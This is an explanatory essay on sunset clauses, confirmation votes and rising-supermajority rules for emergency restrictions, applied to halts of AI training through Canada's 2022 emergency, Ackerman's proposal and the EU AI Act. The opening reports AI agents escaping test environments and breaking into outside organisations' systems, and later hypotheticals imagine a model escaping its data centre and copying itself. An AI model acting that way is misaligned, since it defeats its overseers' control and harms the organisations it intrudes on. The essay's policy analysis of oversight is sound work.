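# Sunset clauses, confirmation votes and escalating supermajorities for emergency restrictions, and their use for temporary halts of AI training

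## What makes an emergency restriction temporary

An emergency restriction forbids or limits an activity immediately, before the usual procedure is complete. Governments have used such restrictions against epidemics and terrorism. In 2026 legislators and regulators began to discuss them for artificial intelligence, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes both incidents. One possible measure is a halt, an order that stops some or all AI training for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and a frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time.

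Rule-making is usually slow on purpose, so that consultations, committees and debates can catch mistakes. If a danger grows by the day, these steps may finish too late, so legislatures sometimes skip most of them. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in about four days, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own coronavirus law in one day.

The drawback of that speed tends to appear later, because once a restriction is in force, the people who imposed it have little reason to review it. An official who lifts a halt will take the blame if something then goes wrong, but hardly anyone will blame them for leaving it in place another month. A restriction can therefore remain after the reason for it has gone, without anyone deciding that it should.

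The standard way to make an emergency restriction temporary is a sunset clause, which ends the restriction on a set date unless someone renews it. English statutes contained such clauses by 1500, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). Sunset clauses also help harsh measures pass, because critics will often let a measure through if they know they will be able to review it later. Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords who wrote the study's foreword, warns that legislators who expect a later review may take too much on trust the first time.

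### The choices every design must make

Promising that a measure will be temporary leaves most of its design undecided. In an invented example, a country's AI safety agency learns on day 0 that a model in training has broken out of its data centre, and the head of the agency orders a halt to all frontier training runs. On day 14 the 100-member national assembly holds a confirmation vote, the first vote by another body on whether to approve a measure already in force. If the assembly approves the halt, it runs for 60 more days. On day 74 the assembly holds a renewal vote on whether to extend it again.

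Whoever writes the law behind this timeline has to settle eight things.

| Choice | Rule in the invented case | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start the halt | The head of the agency, alone | One official can act within hours; a committee takes longer but is harder to panic |
| Time before the first vote | 14 days | How long that official governs without anyone's consent |
| Who votes | The assembly | A court, a cabinet or an international council would face other pressures and know other things |
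| Majority | 51 of the 100 members | Under an escalating supermajority each renewal would need more votes than the last, say 60 on day 74 |
| Length of each renewal | 60 days | Short periods mean frequent review, and little certainty for the companies |
| Fixed cap, a maximum total duration | 180 days | A second renewal, on day 134, could add only 46 days |
| Default at expiry, if nobody has agreed on anything | Training may resume | The rules could instead leave a milder restriction in place |
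| Restart rule, on whether an ended halt may return | No new halt for 90 days without new evidence | Whether the agency can get round the vote |

The restart rule is the easiest to forget, and omitting it can make the other rules ineffective. If the agency may issue a new order whenever an old one expires, it can let the first halt lapse on day 14, order another at once, and repeat this indefinitely. Twenty-six orders would cover 364 days without a vote by the assembly. But if the restart rule is very strict, supporters of a halt will fight to renew it even when the danger seems to have passed, because they know they cannot get it back once it lapses.

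A stricter choice on one of these points can make up for a looser choice on another. A legislature may accept a single official starting the halt if the first vote comes within days, but may want more people involved at the start if the vote is months away. A long renewal period matters less under a low cap. The length of a restriction also need not be set in days. A standstill order, which is an interim order to preserve the present situation until a court or investigator decides, lasts as long as the inquiry does, so the investigator controls its length.

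### Lapse by inaction and termination by vote

Two laws can both describe a halt as temporary but have opposite results if the assembly does not vote. One ends the halt on day 74 unless the assembly votes to keep it, while the other sets no end date but lets the assembly vote to end the halt at any time. Formally, the assembly makes the final decision under both laws.

Now suppose that on day 74 the halt has 46 supporters and 44 opponents, with 10 members absent or undecided. Any decision needs 51 votes. With the clock, the halt ends because its supporters are five votes short. With the power to terminate, it continues because its opponents are seven votes short. Members hold the same opinions in both cases, but the clock shifts the task of putting together a coalition from the opponents to the supporters.

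The two rules give different results only when neither side has 51 votes. If a bare majority is enough and every member votes, this happens only in a tie. Absences and abstentions create more such cases, as in the example, and a higher threshold creates many more. If every decision needs 67 votes and all members vote, any split from 34–66 to 66–34 leaves both sides short, and the default decides the outcome. Under the clock, 34 opponents then form a blocking minority, the smallest group that can defeat a proposal by withholding support, while under the power to terminate, 34 supporters can keep the halt in force against the wishes of the other 66.

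It also matters whether the law requires a majority of votes cast or of all members. If only votes cast count, a 46 to 44 vote in favor of the halt continues it, whether the halt expires unless renewed or lasts until repealed. But the outcome often depends on scheduling too. A speaker who opposes the halt can let it expire by never scheduling a renewal vote, and if the halt has no expiry date, a speaker who supports it can keep it in place by never scheduling a repeal vote. A law can prevent this by requiring a vote by a certain day.

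Molloy and colleagues write that an ordinary law persists until a later law repeals it, and that a sunset clause reverses this default. They define the term broadly, to cover both automatic expiry and expiry that depends on whether the legislature gives or withholds its authorisation. Because the term covers both, there is good reason to read the operative words of any "sunset" before relying on it.

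Those who restrict other people's activity can reasonably be asked to keep justifying the restriction, and an expiry date makes them do so. But it also means that a company that wants to resume training can succeed without persuading the assembly, if it keeps enough members undecided until day 74. The danger might be as great then as it was on day 0. Whether an AI training halt should expire or continue by default depends on whether it would be worse to end it too early or too late.

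### Who could order a halt today

A company can stop its own training, but no public authority in Europe or the United States has a clear legal power to order a general halt. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, comes closest, but its powers mostly cover selling models rather than making them.

Those powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Under *Article 93*, it may request a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article contains no time limit, renewal procedure or vote by another body.

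*Article 101* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This takes time, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine afterwards. The Commission's explanatory page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical dialogue with providers as the first tool and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

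For urgent cases there is a faster route. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August, by the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. Three things have to be true:

- the matter is urgent;
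- there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- the evidence shows an infringement prima facie, that is, at first sight.

The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This is an emergency restriction that starts quickly. The regulation sets no maximum duration or review date for interim measures and requires no confirmation vote.

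That is odd, because the EU did set time limits on the Commission's similar powers over large technology companies. Under the Digital Services Act, interim measures against big online platforms must run "for a specified period of time" and may be renewed, according to the text reproduced by the compliance company Prighter in *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Digital Markets Act has the same rule, in Prighter's *Chapter 5*. The Commission can renew these orders without a second body's agreement, but it must at least decide again. Under the AI Act regulation, an order could stay in force until the Commission withdraws it or a court strikes it down, unless the Commission writes an end date into it. A provider would also have an argument in court, because the regulation rests on two provisions of the AI Act, on evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures.

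It is doubtful that any of this reaches training. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exclusion as covering both pre-training, which produces a base model, and the later training that improves it. On the other hand, providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Pistillo (2025) also notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that providers of covered models must reduce systemic risks during development, and that under the Act's Code of Practice they should continue development only if they judge those risks acceptable. But requiring a company to stop itself is a weaker check than giving someone else the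 power to stop it. The safest reading is that the Commission can threaten the European sales of a finished model, which may well influence what a company trains, but has no clear power to order training to stop.

The summer's incidents are testing these limits. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. According to Constantin, some lawyers were by then arguing that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. On 4 December the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that both companies should expect EU investigations.

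In the United States the powers are still mostly proposals. The executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers show the government their models before release, as described in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Several bills and drafts would go further:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of 23 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsor set this out in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
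- A Senate draft would give Washington the power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, writes Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- California's recommendations of 18 November include emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. That cap would come nearest to a limit on training itself. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published five days later, lists these among proposals that nobody had yet enacted.

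Older laws can still be used to restrict AI. Roll Call reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It restored them after the department lifted the controls later that month. The restriction was short because the department that imposed it chose to lift it. It stopped people from using the two models but did not stop anyone from training another. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry, might also be used, but Lawfare considers it an awkward fit for disputes about AI safety.

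These proposals are part of a wider argument about whether to slow AI down at all. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, while technology executives urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, thinks AI will and should keep advancing. A temporary halt appeals to some people between those positions, who want to slow AI development without a ban. They have the greatest need for the halt to end when the rules say it will.

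No treaty appears to give an international body a power designed for halting AI training. The closest is the UN Security Council's general authority to bind every member state once it finds a threat to international peace. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, including the United States and China, where companies train most of the world's leading models.

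## The case for ending a measure unless an ordinary majority confirms it

The simplest design lets an official impose a restriction alone for a short period, then ends the restriction unless more than half of an assembly votes to keep it. In the invented case, the agency head's halt ends on day 14 unless it gets at least 51 of the assembly's 100 votes.

The main attraction is that one person can order a halt quickly. This matters because a model that has broken out of its data centre could copy itself to other computers while members were still arguing. If nobody else supports the halt, it lapses after two weeks, so one person cannot stop training for longer than that alone.

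A confirmation vote also makes members of the assembly responsible for the halt. Most of them have not seen the agency head's evidence, and a head who needs 51 votes has to show it to them. A head who expects to face the assembly in two weeks is also less likely to order a halt on a hunch. Members, in turn, have to take a position that voters can look up, which they could avoid if the halt continued until the assembly voted to end it. Something similar has happened in the United States under the National Emergencies Act, whose text suggests that Congress would vote on each ongoing emergency every six months. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *National Emergencies Act*, the House and Senate treat the vote as optional.

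An ordinary-majority rule also prevents a minority from ending a halt that most members support. If confirmation required 67 of 100 votes, 34 members could end the halt, and some of them might represent districts where the AI companies employ people. The agency must still find supporters, which seems fair because it knows best why it acted.

### How Canada's Emergencies Act works

Canada has had a law of roughly this kind since 1988. It replaced the War Measures Act, and Parliament defined its terms narrowly to avoid the abuses of that older law, as the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) explains. The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) gives different kinds of emergency different time limits: 90 days for a flood or an epidemic, for example, and 30 days for a threat to public order. A public order emergency goes through these steps:

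1. **Declaration.** The cabinet, acting formally through the Governor General, declares an emergency if it believes on reasonable grounds that one exists. It must describe the emergency and the measures it expects to need, and it normally has to consult the affected provinces first. The declaration takes effect the same day.
2. **Motion for confirmation.** Within seven sitting days, meaning days on which the chamber meets, a minister must put a motion before both the House of Commons and the Senate, with an explanation of the reasons. Each chamber takes up the motion on its next sitting day. If either votes no, the emergency ends that day. If Parliament is on a break when the cabinet makes the declaration, it must meet within seven days.
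3. **Expiry.** The declaration lapses after 30 days. The cabinet can extend it by up to 30 days at a time, as often as it likes, but each extension requires a new motion in both chambers.
4. **Revocation.** Twenty members of the House, or ten senators, can force a debate on ending the emergency. Their chamber must take up the motion within three sitting days and vote after at most ten hours of debate. One chamber can end the emergency without the other, and the cabinet can end it at any time.
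5. **Review and inquiry.** A committee of both chambers reviews how the government uses its powers. Within 60 days of the end of the emergency the cabinet must set up an inquiry, whose report must reach Parliament within 360 days of that end.

This rule is weaker than one that ends a measure unless a majority confirms it. A vote against the emergency ends it, but without a vote it stays in force until day 30. The ten-hour limit on debate applies only to revocation motions, so a chamber can debate confirmation for as long as it likes. In principle, a cabinet could get through the first 30 days without either chamber voting to confirm the emergency, then issue an extension that also takes effect at once. Opponents could force a vote on revocation, but they would need a majority to win it.

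### The emergency of February 2022

No government used the Act until 2022. From 28 January that year, protesters against COVID-19 rules filled the streets around Parliament in Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings to the United States. The city of Ottawa declared a local emergency on 6 February and the province of Ontario followed on 11 February, according to a timeline from the Parliament of Canada. On 14 February Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency under the Act. Its orders banned some public assemblies and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the protests.

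Police cleared central Ottawa over the following weekend. On Monday 21 February, a week after the declaration, the House of Commons confirmed it by 185 to 151 (House of Commons, *Vote No. 32*, 2022). Trudeau's Liberals did not have a majority of seats, so they depended on the New Democrats. The New Democrats' leader, Jagmeet Singh, said his party would withdraw its support as soon as it thought the measures unnecessary, the National Observer reported.

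Minutes after the vote, the Conservative leader, Candice Bergen, filed a motion to revoke the emergency, signed by more than 20 members. But openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #36 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* shows that the House had already agreed to adjourn that night until 28 February. Only sitting days counted toward the deadline for taking up her motion, so the week's break did not count.

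The Senate was still debating the motion on 23 February, and several senators asked why the government needed the powers now that the streets were clear. That afternoon Marc Gold, who represented the government in the chamber, announced that the cabinet had revoked the emergency, and the Senate let him withdraw the motion without a vote (Senate of Canada, 2022). The emergency had lasted nine days and would otherwise have run for three more weeks.

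The government said the emergency was over. But on the Monday, Trudeau had defended keeping the powers partly because groups of truckers were still near Ottawa, hoping to resume the blockade, according to Renfrew Today. The Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2022) records an opposition senator's complaint on the Thursday that nothing on the ground had changed between the House vote and the reversal. The government may instead have feared losing in the Senate, which could have publicly ended the emergency by voting against it. The timing fits either explanation. If the government acted out of fear of losing, the need for a confirmation vote ended the emergency before the Senate voted.

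### What the inquiry and the courts decided

Paul Rouleau, a judge of Ontario's Court of Appeal, led the compulsory inquiry, which examined more than 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses. In its report of 17 February 2023, the Public Order Emergency Commission (2023) concluded that the cabinet had met the Act's very high threshold because it had reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed. The Justice Centre, an advocacy group that disagreed with Rouleau, quotes his remark that "reasonable and informed people could reach a different conclusion".

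The Canadian Civil Liberties Association and others challenged the government's declaration of an emergency under the Emergencies Act. In January 2024, Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that there had been no national emergency to justify it. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed on 16 January 2026. The Act takes its definition of a security threat from the law on Canada's intelligence service, which requires "serious violence" to people or property. Economic disruption from the border blockades was not enough, according to Canadian Lawyer's summary, *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al*. The appeal judges also found that the government had failed to show that existing laws could not deal with the protests.

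The courts found two breaches of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. The ban on assemblies violated freedom of expression because it criminalized even protesters who were not breaching the peace. The financial order violated the protection against unreasonable searches because it made banks disclose customers' property without a warrant. The rulings were unusually tough. Courts in the English legal tradition have mostly deferred to governments that declare emergencies, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026).

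On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). The government argues that the lower courts judged the cabinet with hindsight, when they should have asked whether it acted reasonably on what it knew at the time. It says their approach "neuters the Act" (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). Written arguments are due as late as May 2027, and the court's docket lists no hearing date yet (Supreme Court of Canada, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026).

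As things stand, a majority of the House confirmed an emergency that two courts have found unlawful. This counts against relying on a vote alone, since a vote shows whether enough members want a measure, not whether the law allows it. But the other checks were much slower. The House took a week, while the inquiry took a year, the first ruling took almost two, and a final ruling will come more than five years after the event. Of these checks, only the vote could have ended the emergency while it was in force.

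### Three objections

A vote so soon after a shock may be a formality. Members know little, and few want the blame if they end a measure and something terrible follows. The government can also ask them to trust it. Gold told senators that the government was owed "a certain degree of deference" on its security assessment. The House had fixed the hour at which its debate would stop. Still, 151 of the 336 members who voted, or 45%, voted no, so the result was hardly automatic. Defenders of the design can also reply that even a badly informed early vote puts the government's reasons on the record and commits the assembly to another look after a fixed period, though this reply fails if the later votes become routine.

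A harder objection to answer is that a governing majority will simply confirm its own government's measure. In 2022 Canada's Liberals needed another party's votes, but a government with a majority of seats would not have. A second chamber helps if the government does not control it, and voters can punish a party that approves an abuse, though perhaps years later. Requiring some opposition votes would be a stronger check. South Africa does something like this by requiring a larger majority for later extensions of an emergency. But such a rule lets a minority end a measure that most members think necessary, which the ordinary majority was meant to prevent.

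My own reading of the trade-off would not settle it, because it turns on who appoints the person giving the order.

If the assembly's majority chose the agency head, it will tend to defend the head's decisions. Members have less reason to protect the halt if the head comes from outside the governing party or serves a fixed term that the assembly cannot extend, so a vote requiring an ordinary majority is then a more serious test.

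A measure may also achieve its purpose before anyone votes. By the time the House confirmed the emergency, police had cleared protesters from Ottawa and banks had received the order to freeze accounts. Senator Pamela Wallin said, "The act comes first, then permission is sought." The US War Powers Resolution has the same weakness, since a short military operation can finish before the resolution's time limit expires.

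Defenders can reply that the period of sole control exists so that an official can deal with the danger before a vote. They can also point to the inquiry, which the government had to hold even though it had ended the emergency itself. The Conversation's *Emergencies Act inquiry final report is a reminder* praises the Act for holding ministers to strict criteria before they act and requiring them to justify themselves in public afterwards.

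The objection has less force against a halt of AI training. Police need to clear a street only once, whereas a halt slows training only while it is in force. Developers regularly save the state of a training run and can usually resume from the last saved point, so if the vote on day 14 went against the halt, they would have lost little more than two weeks and the cost of idle computers. The vote would come too late, however, to stop an official who wanted only a two-week delay, for instance to spoil a product launch. Only a later inquiry or a court could deal with that.

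### What an international agency would need

Suppose a treaty let the director of an international AI agency halt training in every member state, but the halt ended unless a council of those states confirmed it by majority vote within 14 days. Canada's experience is a good reason to count calendar days rather than sitting days, because Bergen's motion made no progress while the House was away. The council could meet in time only if each state had a delegate always available, in person or by secure video link, and a government able to send voting instructions within days.

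The treaty would also have to specify what happens if too few delegates attend. If the council needs a quorum, a minimum attendance for a valid vote, either side can block the vote by staying away. This would help opponents if the halt lapses without a vote, and supporters if it continues until the council votes. A fixed meeting date, with no quorum and a majority of the votes cast deciding, prevents this. A handful of states might then decide for everyone, though the absent states would have had the chance to vote.

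Evidence is the bigger difficulty. Canada's Parliament was entitled to the government's reasons, but not to everything the cabinet had seen. The inquiry saw more because the government waived cabinet secrecy over the information ministers had, for only the fourth time in Canadian history, according to CTV News' *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*. The inquiry still needed almost 300 days, and judges later reached the opposite conclusion from the inquiry's.

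A council cannot decide in 14 days whether a new generation of models is safe, so the treaty should give it a narrower question. Delegates might be able to decide whether a model copied itself outside its developer's control, and whether the developer has shown that it can stop this from happening again. They would need computer logs, test results, the developer's reply and an assessment by technical staff who do not answer to the director. The agency's right to collect this material would have to be in place before any emergency, because negotiating access could easily use up the 14 days.

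Some of the evidence, such as trade secrets or the details of a security flaw, would be too sensitive to circulate. The Canadian Act partly addresses this by requiring that orders kept out of the official gazette go within two days to the parliamentary review committee, whose members take an oath of secrecy. The committee can revoke or amend the orders itself. A council could give a few delegates similar access and let them advise the rest. But rival governments may not accept that advice, and delegates who cannot see the evidence will be voting mostly on whether they trust the director.

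## The case for requiring a larger majority at each renewal

If renewal takes only a simple majority, a party with most of the seats can extend its own emergency for as long as its members stay loyal. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that an emergency should begin with a simple majority but need more votes at each renewal, until almost no government could get enough.

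Ackerman starts from the claim that terrorists cannot bring down the state. Traditional emergency powers assume that an invading army or a coup might do so. Article 16 of the French constitution accordingly lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require and decide how long to keep them. Ackerman accepts that another terrorist attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but even if it devastated Washington or New York, he thinks al Qaeda would have no rival government to install and the surviving officials would carry on. Frightened voters would still demand action, and politicians would have every reason to go too far. He therefore worries much more about a government that is "too strong in the long run" than about one that is too weak in the first few weeks.

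This premise explains why he is willing to make an emergency so hard to continue. He leaves open whether rising majorities would suit a war. They may not suit AI if an AI could do the kind of damage that he thinks terrorists cannot.

### Ackerman's timetable

The power Ackerman mainly has in mind is detention. After a major attack, police could hold suspects for 45 to 60 days on weaker evidence than an arrest normally requires. The government could declare an emergency only after an actual attack, because a president can nearly always find a secret report that warns of one. The emergency would then run like this:

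1. The executive acts alone for one week, or for two weeks at most if the legislature is not sitting.
2. A simple majority can continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. A vote of 60% adds two months.
4. A vote of 70% adds two more.
5. Every further period of two months needs 80%.

He does not insist on the figures, and wrote in a shorter version for The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". But he kept the rising majorities in his book *Before the Next Attack*, as a review in Commonweal shows.

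A government could get round the timetable by letting an emergency lapse and then declaring a new one, if this needed only a simple majority. Ackerman's solution, given in a footnote, is to lower the majority needed for a new emergency by the same steps, and at the same speed, as it rose during the old one. If the old emergency had reached the 80% stage, a new one would need 80% during the first two months, then 70%, then 60%, and a simple majority only after six months. However, declaring an emergency after a real second attack, a week after the first emergency lapsed, would also need 80%. Ackerman seems content with this, since he thinks only repeated and devastating attacks could keep support that high.

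Rising majorities also give the executive a new reason to hide its mistakes. If newspapers report that police have locked up innocent people, a president who needs opposition votes cannot rely on party loyalty to renew the emergency. Ackerman therefore wants opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The majority would choose the chair from three opposition nominees. In a presidential system, the opposition would be the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls the legislature.

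The executive would have to give these committees all its documents immediately. The committees would decide what to publish, and before each renewal vote they would report to the other members, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency, an inquest with an opposition chair and an opposition majority would examine how the government had used its powers and publish a report within a year.

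### A measure that loses support

In an invented legislature of 100 members, all of whom vote, support for an emergency falls from 92 to 81 to 68.

| Time since the declaration | Votes needed | Votes in favor | Smallest group that can block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 51 | 92 | 50 | Continues for two months |
| About two months | 60 | 81 | 41 | Continues for two months |
| About four months | 70 | 68 | 31 | Ends |
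| About six months | 80 | No vote | 21 | Not reached |

At four months, more than two-thirds of the members still support the emergency, but it ends because the vote is two short of the required supermajority. Under an ordinary-majority rule, it would have continued with 17 votes to spare. With two more votes, the government would have kept its powers for another two months and then needed 80 votes to renew them.

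Because the renewal failed at the 70% threshold, the footnote on new emergencies would require 70 votes for a new declaration during the next two months and 60 during the two months after that. The government's 68 supporters could therefore bring the emergency back after a two-month gap. If the threshold then rose from 60 to 70 again, they would lose it two months later but could restore it after another two-month gap, so the emergency would be in force about half the time. Ackerman avoids this because he requires an actual attack before any declaration, and the expiry of an old emergency is not an attack. A legislature that copied his percentages without that requirement would get a much weaker rule.

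### Why the majority should grow

Ackerman first argues that people get used to emergencies. A vote every two months makes everyone ask whether the emergency is still necessary, but if the same majority says yes each time, the question soon becomes a formality. Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency by simple majority as often as it likes, and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been in one since its founding. With rising thresholds, everyone can see from the start that the emergency is heading toward an end, because a divided society will not produce 80% majorities for long. He adds that the harm grows with time, since six months in detention damages a person's life far more than a week does. The harm from a halt to AI training would also grow with time, since most developers could absorb a two-week delay, but a year might ruin a small one.

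Another risk is that the governing party will use the emergency to win an election by telling voters that changing leaders now would be unpatriotic. That claim is harder to make when renewing the emergency requires opposition votes, which opposition members can withhold if the government campaigns on it too blatantly.

An executive that will need the minority's votes in four months also has a reason to behave well now. If the police treat an ethnic group harshly, legislators who represent that group can refuse to renew. Ackerman expected this to work better in Europe than in America at the time, because Europe had larger Arab and Muslim minorities. In a halt to AI training, the agency head might stop only the largest runs to keep the votes of members whose districts depend on smaller companies. This is perhaps Ackerman's best argument, because it concerns what happens during the emergency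 as well as when it ends. But a minority whose votes are indispensable can also make demands unrelated to the danger, a drawback he does not dwell on.

Finally, the timetable helps legislators who want to change their vote. Few of them want to oppose a state of emergency a week after an attack. Under Ackerman's rule they can vote for it twice, while their votes hardly affect the result, and then vote against it. They can tell their constituents that they backed the president when it counted and that the situation is now under control.

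Requiring a larger majority at each renewal only works if enough members have doubts. Ackerman points to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) scorecard for the Congress in office on September 11. In the House of Representatives, 115 members took the ACLU's side on 80% of the issues. An 80% vote in the full House fails if 88 members withhold support, so by this measure there were enough. But the same Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded police and surveillance powers, by overwhelming margins six weeks after the attacks. A voting record on 15 issues is weak evidence of what members would do during an emergency.

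Canada's experience gives a rough idea of how much difference the rule could make. Ackerman admired Canada's Emergencies Act for treating different kinds of emergency separately, but thought a rising threshold would have improved its rules for terrorism. In February 2022, the House of Commons voted 185 to 151, or 55%, to confirm an emergency declaration, which would also have been enough for a first vote under his timetable. A renewal at 60% would have needed 202 of those 336 votes, so Justin Trudeau would have had to win over 17 members who had voted against him.

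### Whether support would really fall

The design depends on support declining as the shock wears off. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, think support might grow instead, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions. People who see most of their colleagues agreeing tend to keep their doubts quiet, either because they suspect the others know more or because they fear for their reputations. Groups that mostly agree also tend to move toward a more extreme version of their original view, and discussing the matter again can push them further. A supermajority requirement may strengthen these tendencies.

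In the example above, that would mean some of the 19 members who voted no at two months gave in, and support rose from 81 to 85 instead of falling to 68. The government would then clear the 80% threshold too, and could claim a much stronger mandate than an ordinary majority would have given it.

Tribe and Gudridge admit that nobody can know this in advance. Legislators may resist such pressure better than other people, and the opposition's access to information might help them. They also report Ackerman's answer that this kind of research applies better to juries than to parliaments. He has a point, because a juror deliberates in private with 11 strangers, while a legislator has a party, a press office and voters who may reward dissent. Still, the 2001 vote on the PATRIOT Act shows that dissent can be scarce when it is most needed. If doubters stay quiet for four months, not just six weeks,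 the rising threshold does very little to limit renewals.

Tribe and Gudridge also have doubts about the beginning of an emergency, when the threshold is lowest. Suppose terrorists kill a dozen people in a shopping mall. The attack would be nothing like September 11, but few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it does not count as an emergency. Once the label exists, governments will tend to use it. If an attack came every five years and each emergency lasted six months, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. Tribe and Gudridge also suspect that the most useful work against terrorism, such as translating and sharing intelligence, is dull and permanent. That work needs modest, lasting powers rather than the sweeping, temporary ones in Ackerman's scheme.

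### Whether a fifth of the members should be able to end it

David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown who had represented people detained on national security grounds, accepts in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that the timetable "might actually succeed" in ending emergencies on time. But he worries that it would also end emergency powers while a real emergency continued. At the 80% stage, 21 members out of 100 could block the renewal of powers that the other 79 thought essential.

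Ackerman can accept this only because he expects emergencies to be short, but Cole sees no basis for that expectation. Britain spent thirty years under a state of emergency over its conflict with the Irish Republican Army. More than two years after September 11, Osama bin Laden was still free and al Qaeda still dangerous. People can also deny a threat as irrationally as they can panic over one, so the 21 members might be wrong. Ackerman faults Poland's constitution for ending an emergency after a single extension, whatever the danger, and Cole thinks the same complaint applies to Ackerman's own proposal.

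Ackerman's own essay contains an awkward way out of this. He thinks the US Constitution is too hard to amend, so he would put his timetable in an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could repeal by simple majority. He imagines the Senate voting 75 to 25 to extend an emergency, short of the required 80%. The 75 could then try to abolish the rule. Ackerman hopes that many of them would hesitate, because a vote to destroy a safeguard adopted in calmer times is far harder to defend than a vote for two more months. If they went ahead, he would want the courts to treat the repeal as a warning and scrutinize the emergency more strictly.

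A statutory rule therefore cannot really bind a determined majority, which answers much of Cole's objection, but it also lasts only while most legislators think it worth keeping. If a country wrote the same percentages into a constitution that needed a two-thirds vote and a referendum to amend, the rule would be much more secure, but Cole's 21 members would be a much more serious problem. A country has to choose which risk it prefers, and the case for the constitutional version depends heavily on Ackerman's premise that the state will survive even if the emergency ends too soon.

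Another objection is that an escalating supermajority lets one legislature constrain later ones. Ackerman takes this seriously, having helped fight a 1990s rule that required a 60% vote in the House for tax increases. He thinks emergencies are different because the US Constitution lets Congress suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, only in exceptional cases. That argument works for detention, but it would not obviously work for a halt to AI training, where the Constitution has no similar clause. Supporters of an escalating supermajority for such a halt would need another reason for binding later majorities.

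Cole also doubts that one timetable can suit every power. A government may need better surveillance for decades, and cutting off money to terrorist groups achieves little if it stops after six months. He suggests that lawmakers might need a separate schedule for each power. This would be less elegant, but it seems right, because an order that stops a single training run and an order that stops every large run in the country impose very different burdens. There is no reason for both to need 70 votes on the same day.

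### South Africa's rule and the disaster law

Cole's most practical objection is that an executive would use some other law. The PATRIOT Act gave the US Attorney General a new power to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism, but it required the government to charge or release them within seven days and allowed them to go to a federal court. More than two years later, the Attorney General had never used the power. He had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals without it, mostly under older immigration law, where the new conditions did not apply. Cole expected future governments to avoid Ackerman's timetable in the same way.

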